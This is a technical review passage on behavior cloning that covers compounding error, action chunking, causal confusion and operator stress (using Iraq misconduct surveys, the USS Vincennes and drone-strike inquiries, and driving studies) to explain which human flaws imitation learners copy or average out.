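The theorems show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its clones did not get worse over longer runs. Still, the results undermine the common shortcut of comparing clones by their error on runs held back from the log. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) construct two simple policies, one of which has far lower error than the other on held-back runs but far higher error when it controls the system. They also improved deployed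 performance by changing only the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, and these gains did not always come with lower error on held-back data.

### Chunks and added noise

Robot builders already had two partial remedies. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically when each one works. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy reads the sensors once, then chooses and carries out several actions before reading them again. During a chunk the policy can't respond to its own deviation, so it can't amplify it, and if the machine is stable by itself, the deviation fades. Zhang and colleagues prove that on such a machine, long enough chunks prevent exponential growth.

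Many robots meet that condition because the policy only sets a target position, and a simple low-level controller moves the arm there. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives limits on how often a clone will fail. The limits are tightest when this controller is soft and heavily damped, and loosest when it is stiff and lightly damped. Two robots with equally accurate clones can therefore fail at different rates.

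The other remedy, *noise injection*, suits machines that are unstable by themselves. Engineers add small random disturbances to the operator's commands during a demonstration. The operator has to correct the effects, so the log includes recoveries. Arentz's simulated turbulence did much the same for flight clones in 1994. Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing some of these runs with ordinary ones prevents errors from growing exponentially, provided the operator can recover from the disturbances. In theory, this makes repeated rounds of labeling unnecessary.

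Laskey and colleagues had tried a more elaborate version with people. Their method, DART, shapes the noise to resemble the errors the trained robot is likely to make. When four people taught a robot to reach an object in a cluttered space, DART improved on behavior cloning by 62 percent. In a bed-making task with unfamiliar objects on the bed, a robot trained with DART covered 97 percent of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63 percent for one trained by behavior cloning.

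In an earlier study by Laskey's group, ten people trained a robot to separate objects, and behavior cloning beat DAgger. The researchers suggest that people label recorded states badly because they can't see the effect of each correction. These experiments are small, but they show that DAgger's better bound helps little if the labels get worse.

### What chunking repairs

Two papers from August 2026 question whether compounding error is the main reason that chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunked policies with *delayed* ones, which choose a single action at every step but base it on sensor readings from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates, in percent, on Libero-90 and Robomimic, two sets of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

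| | One action, current view | Chunks | One action, delayed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, average of 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking even though it made as many decisions as the ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot be the whole explanation. Lazzati and colleagues found that the view from about ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current view did. This fits the guess behind *Learning to Fly*, which paired each action with an earlier state to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

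Pauses are also hard to copy from the current view alone. People opening a drawer stopped at the handle for several time steps, perhaps to check their grip, while the scene stayed the same. A policy given only the current view has no record of how long it has already waited, so at each step it moves on with some probability. A policy that works from an older view can reproduce the pause.

Compounding still matters in this account. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a policy using the current view can have errors that grow like $2^H$, and that chunking and delay slow this growth by the same amount. A delayed policy uses an older view, from a time when the robot had had less chance to go wrong. On some tasks, the ordinary policy predicted the human's actions about as well as the delayed one but succeeded much less often than chunking. On Robomimic, where delay alone fell short, Lazzati and colleagues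 attribute chunking's remaining advantage to the way it combines predictions from views of different ages, much as averaging several forecasts can beat a single one.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on what the policy cannot see. In its main task, a simulated robot screws a leg into a table top. One set of demonstrations came from a program that chose its actions using only the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. In a second set, the program also paused and repeated its alignment moves according to a count that the policy could not see. A person supplied a third set.

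The policy trained on the first program did best when it read the sensors after every action. The policies trained on the other two sets did best with moderately long chunks. When they read the sensors too often, they hovered over the leg and aligned the gripper again and again, because two camera frames don't show how many times the robot has already done so.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to remove compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations from the first program, chunks of four actions worked best, which suggests that compounding mattered. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length changed only modestly. They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which a supervisor takes over when the policy goes wrong. This mostly corrected missed insertions and similar errors, but the endless aligning continued because the corrections came from a demonstrator that still paused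 according to a hidden count.

Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 16 or 20 frames instead of two, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they read the sensors after every action or every second one.

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, within the range where Zeng and colleagues also saw errors compound. Both papers find that people act on information that a short-memory policy lacks, and a larger log does not supply that information.

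Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, reach a similar conclusion without human demonstrators. Their experts were networks that received the exact positions and speeds of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The clones received only the last three camera images, so they could not reproduce the expert's policy exactly. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 decisions. After they adjusted for the clones' average prediction error, behavior cloning's shortfall still grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less.

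Foster and colleagues found almost no growth in error in similar tasks where the clone could match the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that *misspecification*, the lack of any available policy that matches the expert, may be a more fundamental cause of growing error than a shortage of data. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, but theory also supports this suggestion. When no candidate policy matches the operator, Foster and colleagues' bound for the simplest kind of cloning contains a term $RH\varepsilon_{apx}$, where $\varepsilon_{apx}$ is the error rate of the best candidate. This term grows with the horizon, and more runs do not reduce it.

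### Learning from the wrong cue

A longer memory can also lead a clone to rely on something that accompanies the operator's action but does not cause it, a risk de Haan and colleagues identified in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). As Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), such a clone has a low error on the log but performs poorly in operation.

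Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the log stores ten frames a second. The driver keeps the car still in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. A policy that receives the car's speed can learn the rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped". This rule matches the driver's action in 99.7 percent of the frames, but a car that follows it will never leave the light. Researchers call this the *inertia problem*. In the related *copycat problem*, a policy that receives its own recent behavior as input learns to repeat its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists both as forms of causal confusion, though it notes that an earlier paper attributed the problem to compounding errors rather than to causal confusion.

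This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Recording more ordinary driving would add examples of drivers pulling away, but also hundreds of stationary frames for each example. In the system that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* examines, a network can get part of the answer exactly right by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to separate the observation into components, train policies that rely on different combinations of them, and test the policies in the environment to see which cues matter. They validated it only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the narrower case in which the misleading cue is the previous action. Because that cue is known in advance, the clone can be trained without being run.

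Pfrommer and colleagues used the fact that engineers can choose the machine's starting state to work out which cues to hide from the policy. They tested this on a simulated cart-pole and a simple arm. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody had shown by late 2026 that a fix for one form of causal confusion carries over to another. DAgger is more general because an expert labels the situations the clone reaches, so a clone stopped at a green light gets the label "go", but it is expensive.

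Causal confusion is also why most robot policies receive only one or two frames, according to Zeng and colleagues. Engineers shorten the memory to prevent copycat behavior, but the policy then has no record of how long it has been waiting. Zeng and colleagues' long-memory policies succeeded, but some tasks required a special network design. The scripted furniture task required 1,000 demonstrations before a long memory with frequent sensor readings clearly beat a short memory with chunks.

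### Operators whose reasons are missing from the log

Zeng and colleagues think human demonstrators inevitably rely on memories, preferences and other information that nobody records. Without this information, an operator looks inconsistent to a learner even if every decision had a good reason. The guarantee of linear error growth for deterministic experts therefore does not apply to most logs of human work.

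Which result applies depends on how long the hidden reason lasts. If it changes independently from one decision to the next, like a brief glance at a mirror, the operator is in effect stochastic. Foster and colleagues' weaker guarantee then holds, so errors grow quadratically at worst and linearly where no single action matters too much. If the reason persists, no policy that sees only the current state can match the operator, and Song and colleagues' experiments are the better guide.

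In the amber-light example, the one in ten drivers who were late drove through 80 percent of the lights and the others drove through 5 percent, so a clone without memory drives through 12.5 percent. Over a journey with ten amber lights, humans and clone both drive through 1.25 on average, but the clone drives through at least one on 74 percent of journeys, compared with 46 percent for the humans. There is no copying shortfall if the score is the number of lights driven through, but if driving through even one spoils the journey, the shortfall is large and a bigger log will not reduce it.

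A clone with a longer memory could match the humans' 46 percent by copying a pattern in the log. A driver who has just gone through an amber light is probably late, and goes through the next one 53 percent of the time. The clone would go through one light by chance and then drive like someone in a hurry.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that small copying errors can grow large in steering and other continuous actions even when the expert is consistent and the record contains every reason for the expert's actions. A human operator's record may also omit some of those reasons, which adds a second problem. Predicting actions in chunks and injecting noise limit how far a deviation grows, but they don't supply the missing reasons.

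DAgger's bound is the easiest to carry over because it does not require any candidate policy to match the operator exactly. The mismatch is included in $\varepsilon_N$, and the shortfall still grows only in proportion to $H$ if the operator could recover from the clone's mistakes. Having the labeler see only what the clone's sensors recorded can reduce the mismatch further, since the labels then depend only on information the clone also has. If the labeler sits in the car and uses cues the clone lacks, such as other drivers' faces, some mismatch will remain however many rounds follow.

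## How operators behave under stress, and what of it reaches the logs

Stress can lead to slips, as when a tired driver brakes late, and to violations, as when an angry driver tailgates a car that cut in. A log may record the late braking or the short gap, but it rarely records the tiredness or the anger.

The best evidence would come from measuring operators' stress while a machine records their commands, but most of the evidence is less direct. The largest surveys of misconduct under stress cover soldiers in Iraq, few of whom were controlling machines from a distance. The most detailed accounts of people at consoles come from official inquiries into single disasters. Researchers have filmed many drivers in ordinary traffic, but drivers are seldom under comparable pressure.

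### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

In 2006, a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq and asked, for the first time, how they treated civilians. The Army repeated the questions in 2007. The table gives the soldiers' answers from both years, as compiled in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011). A behavior counts if the soldier reported it at least once.

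| | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged property needlessly | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6% | 6% |
| Unit members "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% |
| Unit members "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
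| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Arkin cites these surveys in his case for machines that obey written rules. His figure of about 10 percent is the Army's summary for soldiers and Marines together, and the raw figures for soldiers are a little higher.

In their answers about property and violence, soldiers described what they had done. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that the acting Army surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, said at a Pentagon briefing that troops who had angry thoughts were not acting on them. Her statement doesn't fit those answers, though it may be fair for the questions about torture, which asked only for opinions. Only about a third of soldiers would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, so official incident records probably miss much of this conduct.

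In 2006, troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat civilians, according to Harben (2007) in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) reports a similar pattern for mental health in the 2007 survey. It estimates that, among junior enlisted men who had been in Iraq for nine months and spent 24 hours a week outside the base, 19.1 percent of those with signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property needlessly, compared with 9.9 percent of the others.

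In the 2007 survey, misconduct towards civilians became more common over roughly the first nine months of deployment and then declined. Combat experiences such as ambushes, sniper fire or handling human remains accounted for the rise but not the decline. Once the analysts controlled for these experiences, extra months in Iraq no longer predicted more misconduct.

Soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were more likely to say that stress or emotional problems had made them work less carefully than usual, whatever combat they had seen. They slept an average of 5.6 hours a day. Time in Iraq therefore seems to have mattered more for slips, and a soldier's experiences there more for violations. However, each soldier was surveyed only once, so the results compare different soldiers at different stages of deployment, not the same soldiers over time.

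### Ninety minutes of ethics training

After the 2007 results, an American commander in Iraq ordered training in battlefield ethics for all his troops. Officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, down to the lowest rank. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed what their leaders expected them to do in similar situations.

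Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first group answered the 2007 survey three or four months into a 15-month deployment. The training took place in the seventh or eighth month, and the second group answered the same questions three or four months later.

| | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
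| Damaged property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The drop in hitting and kicking could be chance, but the other four changes are too large for that. If the training caused them, much of the misconduct was controllable and depended partly on what soldiers thought their leaders would tolerate. The same unit could then behave quite differently a few months later, and records of its work from the two periods would reflect different standards.

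The study can't prove that the training was responsible. Every soldier was supposed to receive it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not match individuals across the two surveys. Soldiers who had just heard their leaders condemn misconduct might also have been less willing to admit to it, though Warner and colleagues think this unlikely because the survey was anonymous and came several months later. Time alone should have increased misconduct between the surveys, since the second group had seen more combat and was reporting on a period close to the ninth month of deployment, when misconduct peaked in the wider survey.

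In the second group, soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit someone as the rest. But they had also seen more combat, and once the analysis adjusted for combat and other differences, the odds ratio fell to 1.00, meaning the odds were the same.

Combat remained a strong predictor. The researchers scored it from 0 to 45, and each point multiplied the odds of misconduct by 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, compared with 8.2 for the rest. That 10.9-point gap corresponds to about twice the odds of misconduct ($1.07^{10.9} \approx 2.1$).

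The finding about PTSD is less certain than its ratio of exactly 1.00 suggests. Only 28 soldiers in the second group had damaged property or hit someone, and only eight of those screened positive for PTSD, yet the analysis estimated the separate effects of nine characteristics. Depression still nearly tripled the odds, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

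However, a later study, *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013), supports the same conclusion. Aggression had the strongest link with misconduct, with a coefficient of 0.30, followed by witnessing atrocities at 0.14 and fighting at 0.13. The coefficient for PTSD was only 0.04.

Even a strong link between soldiers' stress and their mistreatment of civilians would not show which came first. Thompson and Jetly (2014) point out in *Battlefield ethics training* that stress may lead soldiers to mistreat civilians, but that people who have done or witnessed something they believe to be deeply wrong may also suffer for it afterwards. Thompson and Jetly expect that both happen.

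All of this evidence is soldiers' self-reports, and each soldier decided what counted as "necessary". They were also meeting civilians face to face, often after attacks by people dressed like civilians. Kinne and Stojanov (2016), in *Grounding Drones’ Ethical Use Reasoning*, object that Arkin draws on a counterinsurgency while proposing his machines for other kinds of war. Applying the percentages to someone flying a drone or driving a crane is an even bigger extrapolation.

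Most of this misconduct, such as a soldier kicking a prisoner, would not appear in a control log because it does not involve operating a machine. If a driver flattens a garden wall with an armored vehicle, the log would show the route and perhaps the jolt, but not whether another route was open or whether the driver's friend had died that morning.

### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as descending

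On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data second by second, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with what the crew remembered seeing.

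The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the July 4 weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. When the airliner took off from there, the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

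About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the launch. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about the last four of them. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When it was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide.

| | What the ship's recordings showed | What crew members reported |
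|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | Only a type that airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The false identification has a plausible technical explanation. An operator checked the aircraft's signal with a device that he had to re-aim by hand as the aircraft moved. If he left it pointing at the airfield, it may have picked up the code of a military plane on the ground. He saw the code once, on a separate display, and announced an F-14. The ship's main recordings do not contain the code.

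Investigators found no equipment fault that could explain the reported altitude. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the petty officer reporting a descent could not have been reading his own screen, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical experts attributed the mistake to fatigue, combat, stress and tension. They suggested that because the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected whatever didn't fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment", the term that Arkin later took up. The petty officer repeated his warnings at every pause on the internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

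Three more crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, perhaps only because they had heard him say so. The officer advising Rogers on air defense accepted the report without checking the correct altitude, which was available on his console. He told the inquiry that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, as concluding that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

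It is uncertain how much the false altitude affected the decision to fire. Crist thought the adviser's last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Both men considered Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he had.

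USS Sides, a second American warship about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, offers a rough comparison. One of its operators challenged the same aircraft, read its altitude correctly, and judged it to be a passenger flight. He also recalled a code of the type that airliners use, though not the exact number. He and a colleague said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. One operator on a quieter ship can't prove that stress caused the mistake on the Vincennes, but his judgment shows that an operator could reach the correct conclusion with the equipment of the time.

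The ship's recordings were unusually detailed, and analysts could use them to reconstruct which buttons many operators had pressed and what their screens had displayed. They could not do this for Rogers, his air-defense adviser or the officer directing the ship's weapons, because they had no way to extract data from the display system those three used. The false altitude had also passed from person to person by voice, so investigators relied on testimony to work out who had said what.

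A control log of the engagement would therefore show the failure without its cause. It would pair a missile launch with a climbing aircraft in a civilian corridor, although Rogers was responding to a descending fighter. If $s$ is the situation that the sensors recorded and $\tilde{s}$ the one that the operator believed in, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} P(\tilde{s} \mid s)\,\pi_{op}(a \mid \tilde{s})$$

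The second-to-last factor is the chance of misreading the situation, and the last is the operator's judgment. A log that contains only $s$ and $a$ cannot separate the two. A captain who would never knowingly fire on an airliner, but whose crew misreports one, can produce the same entry as a captain who doesn't care whether the target is an airliner.

### Uruzgan and Kabul: hours to look, and still the wrong conclusion

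The Vincennes crew had minutes to act and believed their lives were in danger. Neither was true of the Predator drone crew involved in an airstrike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010. The crew was in Nevada, watching three vehicles through the drone's camera. An American special forces commander on the ground believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to reinforce the enemy near him. He waited several hours, and then other aircraft attacked the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

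The Army general who investigated found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyze the situation and give the commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. A US Air Force statement (2010) lists communication, decision-making and differences in experience as problems.

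The behavior these summaries describe resembles *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The crew and the ground commander held the same belief, so each could reinforce the other's. The summaries do not mention fear or fatigue among the crew.

A log of the drone's controls would not show the failure. The crew's job was to keep the convoy in view and describe it, while other aircraft carried out the attack. Their stick movements would look like competent flying. The failure was in what they said about the video, so finding it would require comparing a record of their messages with the images.

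In the Kabul strike of August 29, 2021, by contrast, the drone itself fired the missile. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans, and US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car for about eight hours, mistook its stops for an attacker's errands, and thought the containers people loaded into it held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization and had been carrying water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

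Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that execution errors had combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. The teams had watched the car for most of a day, but they were still under pressure because they believed an attack was imminent.

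In this case a control log would contain the mistaken launch after hours of apparently careful tracking. It would not contain the intelligence about a white Corolla, without which following this car makes no sense. Said reported that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, which the operators missed, though he thought the child was easy to overlook in real time. So a recording can omit the operators' reason for acting and still contain evidence that they should have stopped.

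### Distress among drone crews

Inquiries into individual disasters can't show how common stress is among remote crews. Kinne and Stojanov cite two studies of crews in the US Air Force. One found lower rates of PTSD among drone operators than among other troops, and the other found that drone pilots had rates similar to those of pilots who fly in their aircraft. Distance therefore did not spare crews from distress, though some people had expected it to. Kinne and Stojanov link this distress to the unease of watching people closely and then killing them. By 2015 the United States was cutting back its drone flights, partly because of stress and burnout among pilots.

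These findings concern the crews' health, not the quality of their flying or judgment. If the results from Iraq also apply to these crews, a PTSD diagnosis would be a poor guide to which operators behave badly. An operator's recent experiences might be a better guide, but the log of a single flight contains neither the diagnosis nor those experiences.

Experiments show more directly how stress might affect work at a console. According to Thompson and Jetly's review, people under stress have a narrower focus of attention, more lapses and worse short-term memory, and they rely more on mental shortcuts. People short of sleep were less likely to notice that a decision raised a moral question. In at least one study they took longer over moral decisions but did not make worse ones.

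Some of these effects would be visible in a log. A slow response appears as a longer delay between an event and the next command, and a lapse may appear as a missing correction. But if a tired operator never notices that a building might be a school, the log shows a routine approach, just as it would if the operator had noticed and decided to continue.

### Anger, fatigue and distraction at the wheel

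Driving is the best place to measure how often such states occur, because researchers can film ordinary drivers for months. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports on more than 3,500 volunteers who drove their own cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The researchers compared what drivers were doing just before 905 crashes with what they were doing at randomly chosen moments. The last column compares each state with alert, attentive and sober driving.

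| What the video showed | Share of driving time | Odds of a crash, relative to alert driving |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, sadness, crying or agitation | 0.22% | 9.8 times |
| Drowsiness or fatigue | 1.57% | 3.4 times |
| Distraction of any kind | 51.93% | 2.0 times |

Strong emotion was the most dangerous of the three but also by far the rarest. If a state occupies a share $p$ of driving time and multiplies the risk by $r$, and if it really causes the extra risk, then its share of all crashes is about

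$$\frac{p\,(r-1)}{1+p\,(r-1)}$$

This comes to about 2 percent for emotion, 4 percent for fatigue and 34 percent for distraction. The figure for emotion could be too high, because whatever agitates a driver may itself be dangerous, such as another car swerving across the lane. It could also be too low, since a camera misses anger that a driver hides.

The same shares give a rough idea of what a driving log contains. NVIDIA's team collected about 72 hours of driving for its 2016 network. If its drivers had been typical, the log would have included about 10 minutes of visible emotion, a little over an hour of fatigue and 37 hours of distraction. The drivers were probably better than typical, because the engineers had asked them to stay attentive.

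Nearly all of these states would affect the controls in some way, so the log would show results such as late braking, a wandering line or a gap that closes too fast, but not their causes. Dingus and colleagues could identify the causes because they had a camera pointed at the driver's face, while NVIDIA's three cameras pointed at the road.

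## Which flaws a learner copies, averages out or exaggerates

A single log may record angry, tired and attentive drivers responding differently to situations that produce the same sensor readings. A controller can carry out only one action at a time, so it needs a way to choose among the recorded responses. How it chooses largely determines which of the drivers' flaws it repeats.

### Sampling, voting and averaging

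Suppose that 30 percent of drivers forget to signal at a certain junction and 90 percent roll through its stop sign. A well-trained network that predicts the probability of each action will match those shares. If the controller *samples*, choosing each action as often as the network predicts it, it will fail to signal 30 percent of the time and roll through the sign 90 percent of the time. If it always takes the most probable action instead, it will signal every time, but it will also roll through the sign every time.

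Engineers can set a controller between these extremes with a number called the *temperature*, $\tau$, which reshapes the network's probabilities:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the controller samples in proportion, and near zero it takes the commonest action.

| | In the log | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
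| Forgets to signal | 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Rolls through the stop sign | 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

A controller that takes the most common action in each situation removes an error only where operators usually avoid it, so we can't predict from the error's overall rate whether it will disappear. Drivers who forget to signal 30 percent of the time overall might forget 90 percent of the time at the quarter of junctions with confusing layouts, and 10 percent of the time elsewhere. The controller will then never signal at the confusing junctions and always signal at the others. It will fail to signal 25 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the drivers.

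Steering works differently because the action is a number. A network trained on squared error predicts a single angle, and the average of the drivers' angles minimizes that error. Suppose half the drivers steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right. Predicting 10 degrees left is exactly right half the time and 20 degrees off the other half, for an average squared error of 200. Predicting straight ahead is always 10 degrees off, for an average squared error of 100. Training therefore favors driving into the obstacle, even though no driver did so.

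Averaging can also give the controller a milder form of a flaw on every run. If 30 percent of drivers do 60 kilometers per hour in a 50 zone and the rest do 50, the controller will always do 53. Errors that are equally common in both directions, such as wandering within a lane, cancel out, but late braking does so only if other drivers brake too early by the same amount.

Engineers can avoid the obstacle problem by having the network predict several possible actions, each with a probability. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms this way on records of people operating them by remote control. When they switched to a single predicted action, the success rate on a task in which one arm hands a hammer to another fell by 58 percent of its earlier value. The records came from six people with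 different techniques, so averaging is a likely cause, although the change may have hurt performance in other ways too.

### Rule-breaking under stress

The same arithmetic applies to violations that operators commit mainly under stress. Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions, 500 of them made under stress. If the operators break a rule in 20 percent of the stressed decisions and 1 percent of the calm ones, the log contains 100 violations made under stress and 95 made in calm conditions, or 195 in all.

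A controller that samples actions in proportion to how often operators took them can reproduce these two rates only if its sensors can detect the stressful situation. If they can't, it learns the overall rate of 1.95 percent and applies it in every situation. The table shows the expected number of violations for each controller in the same 10,000 situations.

| | 9,500 calm decisions | 500 stressed decisions | Total |
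|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| Sampling, stress detectable | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| Sampling, stress not detectable | 185 | 10 | 195 |
| Commonest action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller that can't detect the operators' stress breaks the rule nearly twice as often as calm operators did, and about a tenth as often as stressed operators did. The total number of violations stays the same as long as the mix of situations does. But if the company uses it only for quiet routine work, the controller will break the rule 195 times in 10,000 decisions, compared with 100 for calm operators.

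The controller has to detect the circumstance that put the operator under stress, such as a truck following too closely.

In practice a log is likely to contain partial clues to the operators' stress. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were made in heavy traffic, including 400 of the 500 stressed ones. The operators broke the rule in 96 of the 2,000 heavy-traffic decisions (4.8 percent) and in 99 of the other 8,000 (1.2 percent). A controller that samples actions in proportion to how often the operators took them will break the rule four times as often in heavy traffic as in lighter traffic, even if traffic did not affect the operators' decisions and merely tended to be heavy when they were stressed.

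A controller that always takes the operators' most common action commits no violations in this example, because even stressed operators usually complied. If they had broken the rule 60 percent of the time under stress, a controller that could not detect stressful situations would still always comply, because the overall violation rate would be only 3.95 percent. If its sensors clearly identified those situations, it would break the rule in all 500 stressed decisions, compared with the operators' 300, so better sensors would lead to more violations.

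### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Researchers have tested these effects most thoroughly in chess, where the website Lichess has recorded over a billion games and gives every player a skill rating. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained only to imitate players can outperform all of them.

They first prove that sampling in proportion is not enough. If $k$ experts contribute equally to the data, the expected score of the model $\bar f$ is the average of the experts' scores:

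$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The model therefore does better than the weaker experts but never better than the best one. This result applies to single decisions in a fixed set of situations. Over a whole run, a proportional copy can do worse than the average of its operators, as in the earlier example of ten amber lights.

A controller run at a low temperature, which favors the most probable actions, can beat the best expert it learned from. In the simplest case, a single expert knows which of ten actions is right but picks one of the ten at random 80 percent of the time. The expert then takes the right action with probability 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 and each wrong action with probability 0.08. A controller that takes the most common action is therefore always right, even though the expert is wrong 72 percent of the time.

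Combining data from several experts can also correct their mistakes. If two experts contribute equal amounts of data and each makes a different mistake 60 percent of the time, the right action makes up 40 percent of the combined data and each mistake makes up 30 percent. A learner that picks the most common action will then choose the right one, even though each expert is usually wrong.

These examples depend on the errors being scattered. Tired drivers, however, tend to make the same error, braking late, and if most of them do so at the same point, the learner will copy it.

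To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on Lichess games from 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each received the games as text, without a picture of the board or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

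At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should take more than 90 percent of the points. The 1500 model did not surpass its best players.

For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often move sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

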